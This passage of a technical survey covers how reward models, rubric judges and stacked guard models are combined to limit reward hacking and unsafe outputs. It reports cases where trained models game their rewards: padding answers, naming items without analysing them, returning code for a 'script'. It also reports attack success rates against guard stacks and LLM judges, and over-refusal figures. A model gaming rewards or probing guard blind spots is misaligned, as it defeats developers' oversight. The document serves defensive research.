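Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained five much smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, varying only the random seed. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then optimized a language model against the small models and measured the true quality of its answers with the large one.

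In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by as much as 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Over-optimization did not occur when the ensemble used the minimum score or penalized variance between the models' scores, but it did occur with the mean score when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced over-optimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which made the answers noticeably worse. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was producing answers that some of the models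 scored too high.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes the same problem in reasoning models, where a policy that maximizes an ensemble's mean quickly finds answers that some members, but not all, score too highly. The paper also reports that conservative training on fixed data amplified reward hacking (exploiting a reward's errors) when the models later adapted online.

Ensembles remain the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). But several full models take a lot of memory, so many developers instead train small separate parts on top of one shared network. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues gave one network three output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. This prevented over-optimization about as well as three separate models did, and it took one pass through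 the training data instead of three.

### When every member makes the same mistake

No rule can handle the case in the last column of the earlier table. If all five models give a bad answer a 10, the minimum is also 10 and the variance is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this happens with real reward models.

In one study, researchers pretrained five versions of a language model from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But they disagreed more about a trained policy's answers, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

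The table shows how often the answers chosen by best-of-n sampling beat those of the starting model, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble had five members of the largest size tested.

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
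| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

More varied ensemble members helped, but the minimum did slightly worse than the mean. These tests optimized much less strongly against the reward models than those of Coste and colleagues, who chose from up to 12,500 answers. With only 64 candidates, there is less chance of including an answer that one member scores far too high, and the minimum still discards four of the five estimates. *A Unifying Lens* gives a similar explanation and adds that the mean should suffice when a strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to its reference.

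Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. With the smallest reward models, cutting the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the larger model's score for helpful answers from 1.03 to −0.35 when the policy trained on a single reward model. With the mean of a varied ensemble, the score still fell, but by less, from 1.75 to 1.22.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for features of the outputs that all the members rewarded. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length and the amount of text they copied. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong. Because every member rewarded these changes, taking the minimum score did not veto them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest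 that training moves the policy into regions far from the preference data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much less reliable a reward model becomes when answers contain tokens that its training data did not support in that context. Their reward model agreed with a larger one on 75.91% of comparisons when all tokens were supported, but on only 58.10%, not far above chance, when some were not. Ensembles of four models still suffered from over-optimization, even when they used the minimum of the models' scores or a variance penalty.

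Their remedy adds a veto based on different information. They train the reward model to predict the next token in its training data as well as to score answers. If the policy chooses a token that the data don't support, the method assigns it the lowest possible value, whatever the reward model's score. With this veto, the true quality of the answers kept rising throughout training at all three reward-model sizes. But the veto can also exclude good answers that are unlike anything in the preference data.

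### Why more members may not help

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much extra members contribute when their errors are correlated. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / ( 1 + (J − 1) · ρ )

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of such models can be worth more than two.

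Searching through more answers makes the remaining error more harmful, because the search favors answers that the ensemble overrates. If the ensemble's average error on the prompt is zero and v measures the spread of its error, the expected overestimate for the best of K answers is at most √(2 · v · ln K). For five models whose errors follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.6. The limit is then 1.7 points for 10 answers and 3.3 for 10,000. Adding unlimited models with the same correlation would lower the limit for 10,000 answers only to 3.0.

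The models' scores also cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If every model gives an answer a score of 5, its true quality could be 5, or it could be 2 with a shared error of 3. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so no combining rule that uses only the scores can detect a shared error. Detecting one requires an outside measure of quality, but if that measure is noisy, its errors look exactly like errors the models share. Afrin and Shihab therefore suggest two independent checks, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate model.

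Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that if the reward models' errors average out to zero, training on the mean of n models approaches the result of training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also show that if the models share a bias, training approaches the policy that is best for the biased reward, so adding models makes the result more consistent but not more correct.

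Even without a shared bias, the guarantee can be weak when the KL penalty coefficient β is small. The gap also depends on a constant that can be as large as exp(2M/β) / β, where M is the largest reward in absolute value. With M = 5 and β = 1, the constant could be about 22,000. This is a worst case, but reward errors always have a larger effect when β is small.

### A cautious ensemble without reward models

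DPO has no separate reward models to combine, but a developer can combine the implicit rewards, β · ln( p(y) / q(y) ), of several trained models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* uses this to build a cautious ensemble called PEPO. It divides the preference data into separate parts, trains one policy on each and takes the lowest implicit reward for every answer. Leaving aside a correction factor for each policy, the best policy for that reward is

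p(y) = q(y) · exp( lowest of ln( pᵢ(y) / q(y) ) ) / Z = lowest pᵢ(y) / Z

The reference model cancels out, which leaves the rescaled minimum that Vyas and colleagues used for copyright protection.

A program can sample from this distribution by drawing answers from one policy and rejecting some of them, much as in consensus sampling. If it keeps trying until an answer passes, low overlap again leads to many attempts and may turn weak agreement into a confident answer. The paper suggests having the system answer "I do not know" after a set number of failures but leaves this for future work.

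The paper proves that PEPO can compete with any policy whose usual answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other answers poorly. The proof applies only to a finite list of prompts and answers and requires many members. With one prompt, 1,000 possible answers and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 65 members. The experiments used far fewer, and two or three were enough to stop the decline that ordinary DPO showed after its first few passes through the data. With 7-billion-parameter models, adding more members made results worse because each member had less data.

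Most of the experiments combined the policies token by token to save time. The table compares how often the trained models' answers beat the starting model's with the win rates of two other methods designed to prevent over-optimization.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

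These comparisons cover general answer quality, not safety. Separate data should make the members' random errors more independent than different seeds alone would. But the members still start from the same language model and learn from the same kind of preference labels, so they could all favor lists or long answers.

### Pooling estimates before combining goals

A developer may have several reward models for each goal, such as three for helpfulness and three for safety, all with a reference score of zero. Applying one rule to all six at once treats errors in the models the same way as real conflicts between the goals.

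| | Helpfulness scores | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 3, 3, −3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Unsafe answer | 6, 6, 6 | −2, −2, −2 |

The mean of all six scores is 1.5 for the safe answer and 2 for the unsafe one. The minimum is also higher for the unsafe answer, at −2 compared with −3, because one helpfulness model mistakenly gave the safe answer a very low score. Averaging within each goal first gives (1, 2) for the safe answer and (6, −2) for the unsafe one. The sums of log-sigmoids are then −0.44 and −2.13, so the safe answer ranks higher.

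Adding log-sigmoids *within* a goal would count duplicated information more than once, as any plain product does. If five copies of a safety model each gave an answer an 80% chance of being safe, the product would be 33%. The independence assumption is more plausible for different goals than for repeated estimates of the same one.

Averaging isn't always the best way to combine models that score the same goal. If three safety models score an answer 2, 2 and −4, their mean is 0, which the sigmoid converts to a 50% chance of being safe. With β = 1, the cautious score is −2.9, or about 5%. A developer who worries more about missed harm than about needless refusals might use the cautious score for safety and the mean for helpfulness. If the −4 is a mistake, however, the cautious score suppresses a harmless answer.

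## Grading with criteria that can veto

A reward model's single score doesn't show what an answer got right or wrong. Developers can instead write a list of separate criteria, called a rubric, and have a judge model check an answer against each one. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea from educational testing to AI evaluation and then to training, where the judge's verdicts become a reward. Whether one failed criterion can veto an answer depends on how the developer turns the verdicts into a number.

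### Why a weighted sum can favor the wrong answer

The usual reward is a weighted average of yes-or-no verdicts:

R = Σ wᵢ·sᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to advising an immediate emergency call and a weight of 1 to each of ten minor points, such as explaining possible causes. An answer with the emergency advice and four minor points scores 9/15, or 0.60. An answer with all ten minor points but no emergency advice scores 10/15, or 0.67. A weight above 6 would put the first answer ahead, but a rubric with more minor points would need a larger weight still.

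*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tells the model that writes its rubrics to label a criterion "essential" if leaving it out invalidates the response. A weighted sum doesn't enforce that label, because it only deducts some points when a response fails the criterion.

Weights can also misrepresent how much each criterion matters when the judge gives graded scores. Suppose it gives 0.9 for meeting one criterion and 0.1 for failing it, but 0.7 for meeting another and 0.5 for failing it. With equal weights, the first criterion has four times as much effect on the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this problem and the many ties that result from converting the scores to yes or no.

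*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the damage in medical training. After a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on a weighted sum of rubric criteria, its score on the usual kind of rubric ("coverage") rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians ("appropriateness") fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

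The incentive was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to name an extra medical item without analyzing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. An answer could therefore lose its most important recommendation, name an extra item without analyzing it, and receive a higher reward.

### Multiplying the reward by a gate

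The simplest remedy is to multiply the sum by a gate. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do banking work, uses

R = G · Σ wᵢ·sᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where G is 1 if the answer meets every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise. If the emergency advice were mandatory in the earlier example, the answer without it would score 0 instead of 0.67. For some tasks, the benchmark's code instead subtracts 1 for each failed mandatory criterion and raises any negative result to 0. The outcome is the same because the weighted average never exceeds 1. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, has a similar gate: a confirmed violation of a listed pitfall removes the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria. As with any reward of zero, the effect on the trained model is only a soft veto.

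*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) as an earlier case in which veto-style rewards worked well. In an outside test, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared the model that Huang and colleagues released with the Qwen3 model it was trained from. The released model did better on several tests of open-ended answers but worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test instruction following. The comparison covered the whole training method and didn't include a version with additive rewards, so it doesn't show whether the veto helped.

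The strictest rule makes every criterion a veto. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in a benchmark for following complex instructions, where an answer counts as correct only if it meets all its criteria. Li and colleagues cite this paper too as an earlier case of veto-style rewards. The training method in *AdvancedIF* raised the benchmark score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 6.7 percentage points, but it also included a specially trained judge and extra criteria against reward hacking, so the gain doesn't show how much the veto contributed.

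CARE gives a veto only to criteria that guard against reward hacking. At each training step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the high score came from exploiting a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds an anti-hacking one. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the model returned Python code because the rubric asked only for "a script". The judge added a criterion that the script had to be a sports broadcast or announcement. The reward is

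R = (share of all criteria met) · s₁ · … · sₘ

where s₁ to sₘ are the verdicts on the anti-hacking criteria. If an answer meets ten ordinary criteria and fails one anti-hacking criterion, averaging gives it 0.91 and the veto gives it 0.

To isolate the effect of the veto, Li and colleagues kept the method for finding loopholes but averaged the anti-hacking criteria with the rest instead of letting them veto. Compared with averaging, the veto raised the score with a 7-billion-parameter model from 3.4 to 5.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of general answer quality. It also raised scores on two instruction-following tests, from 80.8 to 82.9 on InfoBench and from 63.4 to 64.4 on FollowBench's strict measure. This is the clearest evidence for a veto among these designs, although the gains on the instruction-following tests are modest.

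*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion as essential or additional and allows partial credit. Its gate sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. A second gate does the same for repetition loops and mixed languages.

Before applying the first gate, the method rescales each criterion's scores within the group of answers to the same prompt, so whether an answer passes can depend on the other answers. Suppose one answer scores 0.95 on two essential criteria and all the other answers score 1 on both. If 0.95 counts as a pass, rescaling stretches the range from 0.95–1 to 0.5–1. Both of the answer's 0.95 scores become 0.5, and it loses its whole reward.

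On three training sets, the method raised the average score over 15 visual benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The baseline was training that checked only the final answer, not training with an additive rubric. The rubrics, the way of checking them, the rescaling and the gate all changed together, so these results don't show how much the gate contributed.

### Conjunctions inside a sum

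A developer can also require criteria to hold together in small groups and add up the groups. ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, divides a medical checklist into two to five dimensions, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. A dimension counts only if the answer meets all its criteria:

R = Σ Wₖ · (product of the verdicts in dimension k) / Σ Wₖ

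where Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in dimension k. This makes an isolated success worth much less. Suppose a dimension has three criteria that pass independently. If the other two pass 90% of the time, raising the third's chance by 10 percentage points adds 8.1% of the dimension's weight to the expected reward. If one of the others passes only 10% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.9%.

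Each dimension also has a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole dimension fail, such as delaying urgent care. Requiring an answer to meet every criterion can't by itself penalize behavior that no criterion mentions. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the additive reward by 0.3 points, but lowered the reward from grouped criteria by 1.4 points and the reward from ProRubric's rewritten dimensions and failure clauses by 5.8.

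The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with each trained version averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped conjunctions | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
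| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, but the veto may not be the reason. Letting the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score worked at least as well, and so did ProRubric with partial credit for each dimension, so the paper doesn't claim that a hard conjunction is better. All these versions avoid scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results. Failure clauses added 2.3 points, less than the reported margin of 2.7 for ProRubric's own score.

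Every trained version also scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The paper attributes this to adding scores across dimensions, which still rewards extra material. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a single dimension has no scores to add and reached only 36.9.

The results also depend on the subject. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. In creative and other writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the plain weighted sum.

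*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes a related approach, using a graph to record which criteria depend on others. For example, an answer could get credit for stating the right dose only if it named the right drug.

RUBAS applies strict criteria to agents that use software tools. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, score an agent's tool use, the inputs it gives to tools, its final response and its helpfulness, each from −1 to 1. Violating a strict criterion gives that dimension a penalty score, but the reward is still a weighted average of the four. For legitimate tasks in sensitive areas, the weights are 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 2.5. If the penalty score is −1, an agent that breaks a strict rule on tool use but is otherwise perfect gets

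(−2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 8.5 = 0.41

An agent that is perfectly safe but completely unhelpful also gets 0.41, so the strict criterion acts as a veto within its dimension but not over the whole reward.

RUBAS reduced Qwen3-8B's average risk over four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its accuracy in calling tools fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. A stricter alternative reward multiplies yes-or-no checks, so on a harmful request the agent earns it only if it finishes, refuses and calls no tools. Average risk with that reward was 24.2%. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-14B, at 24.8% for RUBAS and 26.4% for the stricter reward. Training GLM-4.7-Flash on the stricter reward broke down, and the resulting model mostly repeated text or failed to call tools. RUBAS reduced GLM-4.7-Flash's risk from 37.1% to 28.2%.

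These comparisons suggest that more detailed feedback can matter more than strictness, although the two rewards also checked different things. The ablations changed the dimensions' weights or removed whole dimensions, so they don't show what the strict criteria contributed.

### When almost every answer scores zero

Requiring many criteria at once makes rewards rare. If an answer has an independent 80% chance of passing each of ten criteria, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten.

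Most of these methods use group-relative training (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If every answer scores zero, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With the 11% pass rate, about 40% of groups of eight contain only zeros. If answers met each criterion only half the time, 99% of groups would contain only zeros. A weighted sum would still distinguish an answer that meets nine criteria from one that meets three.

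The single-dimension version of ProRubric had this problem. About two thirds of its groups received identical rewards, and it had the lowest coverage of the ProRubric versions. Rewards are much less sparse when each conjunction contains fewer criteria. If a developer divides the ten criteria into five pairs, each pair passes 64% of the time and only 0.6% of answers score zero.

A gate on one or two essential criteria also leaves most groups with varied rewards, unless the model almost always fails those criteria. If it does, the model learns nothing from the gate on the prompts where it most needs to improve. The gate doesn't discourage unsafe answers there, because no answer in the group scores higher.

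### When the judge wrongly fails an answer

A veto also magnifies a judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an answer meets. Under an equally weighted sum, a perfect answer loses 3% of its reward on average. If any of ten criteria can veto, and the mistakes are independent, the same answer loses its whole reward 26% of the time.

Errors also accumulated across criteria for the judge that Yu and colleagues trained. It was right on 95.0% of individual criteria, but samples had about three criteria each, and it got all of them right for only 87.3% of samples.

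CARE shows that unreliable veto criteria can be worse than none. With GPT-4.1's reference answers, other leading models agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about reward hacking, and people agreed with 99.1%. Without the reference answers, agreement fell to 65.3% and 67.1%. The InfoBench score also fell, from 82.9 to 77.4, below the 81.2 from ordinary rubric training with no anti-hacking criteria. Li and colleagues warn that a veto amplifies the effect of a badly specified constraint.

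### When the judge gives undeserved credit

A criterion can't veto an answer that the judge wrongly passes, whatever the formula. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how training exploits such errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medicine and on science, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria the judge had newly credited and counted a credit as undeserved if three leading models all rejected it.

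| Judge in training | Subject | Agreement with the three models' majority | Undeserved share of new credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The four runs produced 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, with about seven times as many from the weak judge as from the strong one. The types of error were almost the same for both. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer left unstated, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

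The first type of error is a particular risk when several requirements must all be met. ProRubric's judge reads all of a dimension's requirements together and returns one verdict, so it could pass the dimension after finding only some of them. A developer can avoid this by asking for a separate verdict on each requirement and multiplying the verdicts in code, as CARE does for its anti-hacking criteria, but then any one wrong failure can reduce the reward to zero.

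Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested more directly whether judges require the content specified by a criterion. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When they deleted only generic statements, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore reduced credit surprisingly little.

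MetaRubric puts a veto inside each criterion. The judge gives three scores, for whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest becomes the criterion's score. Removing these evidence checks, along with a related limit on the whole reward, lowered results by 1.22 points on a medical test and 2.59 on a dental one. Each result comes from a single training run. The same judge supplies all three scores, so one misreading could raise them all.

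An ordinary program can check a criterion that has a definite answer. In Yu and colleagues' system, the judge extracts a value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program then compares the two. This reduced undeserved credit from 21.2% to 18.0% on answers designed to fool the judge, and from 15.1% to 11.5% on answers that never stated a final choice. RUBAS uses programs to check every criterion except whether the agent refused.

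Even an accurate judge can veto only what the rubric covers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded the presence of something such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or free of something unwanted. After medical training with the strong judge, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Gates on the existing criteria would probably have missed most of these faults, because few of those criteria addressed them.

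## Combining guard models around a deployed system

A gate in training makes a bad answer less likely but can't rule it out, so developers also check requests and answers once a system is in use. A guard model that blocks an output applies a hard veto. With several guards, the developer must choose how many have to flag a request or answer before the system blocks it. That choice affects both how much harm gets through and how many harmless requests the system refuses. In this section, a high score from a guard is a vote to block.

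### Four arrangements

Under an any-block rule, the system blocks an output if at least one guard flags it. Under a quorum rule, it blocks the output if a set number of guards flag it. Under averaging, it blocks the output if the guards' mean score crosses a threshold. In a cascade, a guard that needs little compute screens every output and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger guard.

Suppose five guards each catch 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly refuse 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Under the any-block rule, a harmful output escapes only if all five guards miss it, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. A harmless output gets through only if all five guards pass it, which has a probability of 0.98⁵, or 0.904. For a quorum of three, the probability of catching harm is

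10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

The last column of the table assumes about a million harmless requests.

| Flags needed to block | Harm caught | Harmless requests refused | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any guard blocks) | 99.97% | 9.6% | 96,000 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.008% | 78 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.00008% | 0.8 |
| 5 (all must flag) | 32.8% | almost 0% | 0.003 |

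If those million requests came with 100 harmful ones, requiring one flag instead of two would catch less than one extra harmful request and refuse about 92,000 more harmless ones. The change may still be worthwhile if a single miss could be catastrophic.

Averaging reflects how high each guard's risk score is, which a count of flags doesn't. But with five guards and a threshold of 0.5, one guard can't block an output by itself, because even a score of 1 adds only 0.2 to the mean. If one guard gives an output 0.99 and the other four give it 0.05, the mean is 0.24 and the system releases it. With a threshold of 0.2, a score of 1 from one guard could block an output, but so could a score of only 0.2 from each of the five.

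Averaging log odds instead gives the most certain guard the most influence. The same five scores then combine to 0.19, but if the first guard gave 0.999999 instead of 0.99, the result would be 0.60 and the system would block the output.

### Either stage of a cascade can license

In the simplest cascade, the system blocks an output only if the screen flags it and the stronger judge then agrees. Either stage can therefore license the output. The share of harm that the cascade catches is

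share flagged by the screen × share of those flagged by the judge

A cascade can't catch more harmful outputs than its first-stage screen flags, because the second-stage judge reviews only flagged outputs. If the screen catches 80% of harmful outputs, the cascade catches at most 80%, even with a perfect judge.

Developers therefore make the screen much more sensitive than they would if it worked alone. A false alarm adds only some computation, because the judge can still release the output. Suppose the screen flags 98% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, and the judge flags 80% of the harmful outputs it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. Together they block 78.4% of harmful outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones. The judge alone would block 80% and 2%, but it would have to process every output instead of about one in twenty.

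The fall in refusals from 2% to 0.1% again depends on the errors being independent. Harmless requests that look suspicious to the screen may well look suspicious to the judge too. If the screen escalated every harmless request that the judge would wrongly refuse, the refusal rate would stay at 2%.

### What independence hides

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the standard formula for two guards that see the same inputs. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the harmful ones, the probability that both miss is

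p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √( p₁ · (1 − p₁) · p₂ · (1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two guards that each miss 20% will both miss 4% of harmful inputs if their errors are independent, but 12% if ρ is 0.5. Correlated false alarms have the opposite effect under an any-block rule, because the guards refuse many of the same requests. With 2% false alarms each, the pair refuses 3.96% of harmless requests if the errors are independent and 2.98% if ρ is 0.5.

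Guards can all share a blind spot, just as reward models can share errors, and this can remove most of the benefit of an any-block rule. Suppose no guard can recognize 10% of the harm, and each guard independently catches eight ninths of the rest. Each guard still catches 80% of the harm overall. The table compares this case with independence and with the worst possible correlation.

| Flags needed to block | Harm caught if misses are independent | With the shared blind spot | Lowest possible |
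|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 90.0% | 80% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 67% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 49.9% | 0% |

With the blind spot, refusing a request after one flag instead of three catches only one percentage point more harm. If the false alarms are still independent, it also blocks more than 1,000 times as many harmless requests.

Counting misses gives the worst case for a quorum of three. If five guards each miss 20% of harmful outputs, they average one miss per harmful output. A harmful output is released only if at least three guards miss it, so at most a third can get through. By the same argument, a quorum of three could refuse up to 3.3% of harmless requests, more than 400 times the rate if the guards' errors were independent.

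Formal guarantees for quorums often depend on independence. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, use several layers of one language model as a committee that looks for malicious instructions in outside documents. The committee can either count votes or add up scores. If each of n layers has a false-alarm rate of β and c votes are needed, their bound on the committee's false-alarm rate is

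exp( −2n · (c/n − β)² )

With 20 layers, a per-layer error rate (β) of 0.1 and a quorum of half, the bound on the combined error rate is about 0.17%. This assumes that the layers' errors are approximately independent, but all the layers belong to the same network and process the same text. If they all made the same mistakes, the combined error rate would stay at 10% however many layers voted. In tests on ordinary harmless tasks, the method's false-alarm rate was below 1%.

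A majority vote also needs members that are usually right. Condorcet's jury theorem states that a majority is more accurate than its members if they err independently and each is right more than half the time. An attack can break the second condition. If it cuts each guard's detection rate to 40%, a quorum of three out of five catches 32% of harmful outputs, while an any-block rule catches 92%.

Variety can still help when one member falls below that level. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested an attack on language models that grade other models' answers. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against the small model Gemma-3-4B, which didn't meet the theorem's condition, and 19.3% of the time against a majority vote of seven different models. Maloyan attributes the lower rate to the committee's variety.

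### Seven safeguards assembled

In an August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and measured how they worked together under an any-block rule. Two were filters for unusual text, one was a guard model with 8 billion parameters, and two were probes, small classifiers that read Vicuna's internal activations. The sixth was a system prompt that encouraged refusals. The seventh, an aggregator, had Vicuna answer several altered copies of a request, sorted the answers into refusals and non-refusals, and returned one from the larger group.

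The safeguards were tested on 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to harmful ones, and on 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals. A refusal counted whether it came from a safeguard or the model.

| | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal prompt alone | 39% | 86% |
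| At least one of the seven, tested separately | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction if the seven refused independently | 81% | 97% |
| All seven assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

The separate tests implied that the combined guard models would refuse 60% of the matched prompts, but they refused 83%. They refused every prompt that any model had refused alone, plus 23 that none had refused alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that two of the safeguards change the model's input. The refusal prompt changes its instructions, and the aggregator changes the text it answers. Together they can cause a refusal that neither causes alone. They can also change the activations that the probes read. The any-block formula treats each member's verdict as fixed, so it can't account for these interactions. Removing the guard model lowered the stack's refusals only from 83% to 82%.

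The 81% prediction assumes that the members refuse independently, but it counts the model's own refusals seven times. If every safeguard's total includes the 8% that the model refuses anyway, counting these once lowers the prediction to about 68%. This is well below the measured rate, so independent refusals alone would not explain it.

Adding six other safeguards to the guard model gave little extra protection. An automated attack succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected model, 3% against the guard model alone and 2% against all seven safeguards. The last two rates were too close to distinguish, yet the full stack refused more than three times as many matched harmless prompts as the guard model alone. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards let through 57% of attacks, more than the 47% expected from their separate results.

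The 3% success rate against the guard model also depended on the attack. A different automated method got past it 19% of the time, despite using about a thirtieth as many attempts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't show that particular pairs of safeguards shared weaknesses. Without the guard model, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but two runs of the same attack against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Most of the agreement arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. When all seven safeguards faced the same attack prompts, four of them failed together mainly because they almost always let the model's own answer through.

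These refusal rates are much higher than a public service would have on ordinary traffic. Many of the prompts were borderline cases between harmless and harmful, and Vicuna-7B is a small, old model. One probe, set to flag about 1% of general instructions, flagged 26% of the matched harmless prompts. The gap between the separate and assembled results is more informative than either rate, and a developer can measure it only by testing the assembled system.

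### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic changed its guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Some harmful exchanges passed both because neither classifier checked the whole exchange. The researchers replaced the pair with one classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. The new classifier used 50% more computation, but people hired to attack the system found serious weaknesses about half as often.

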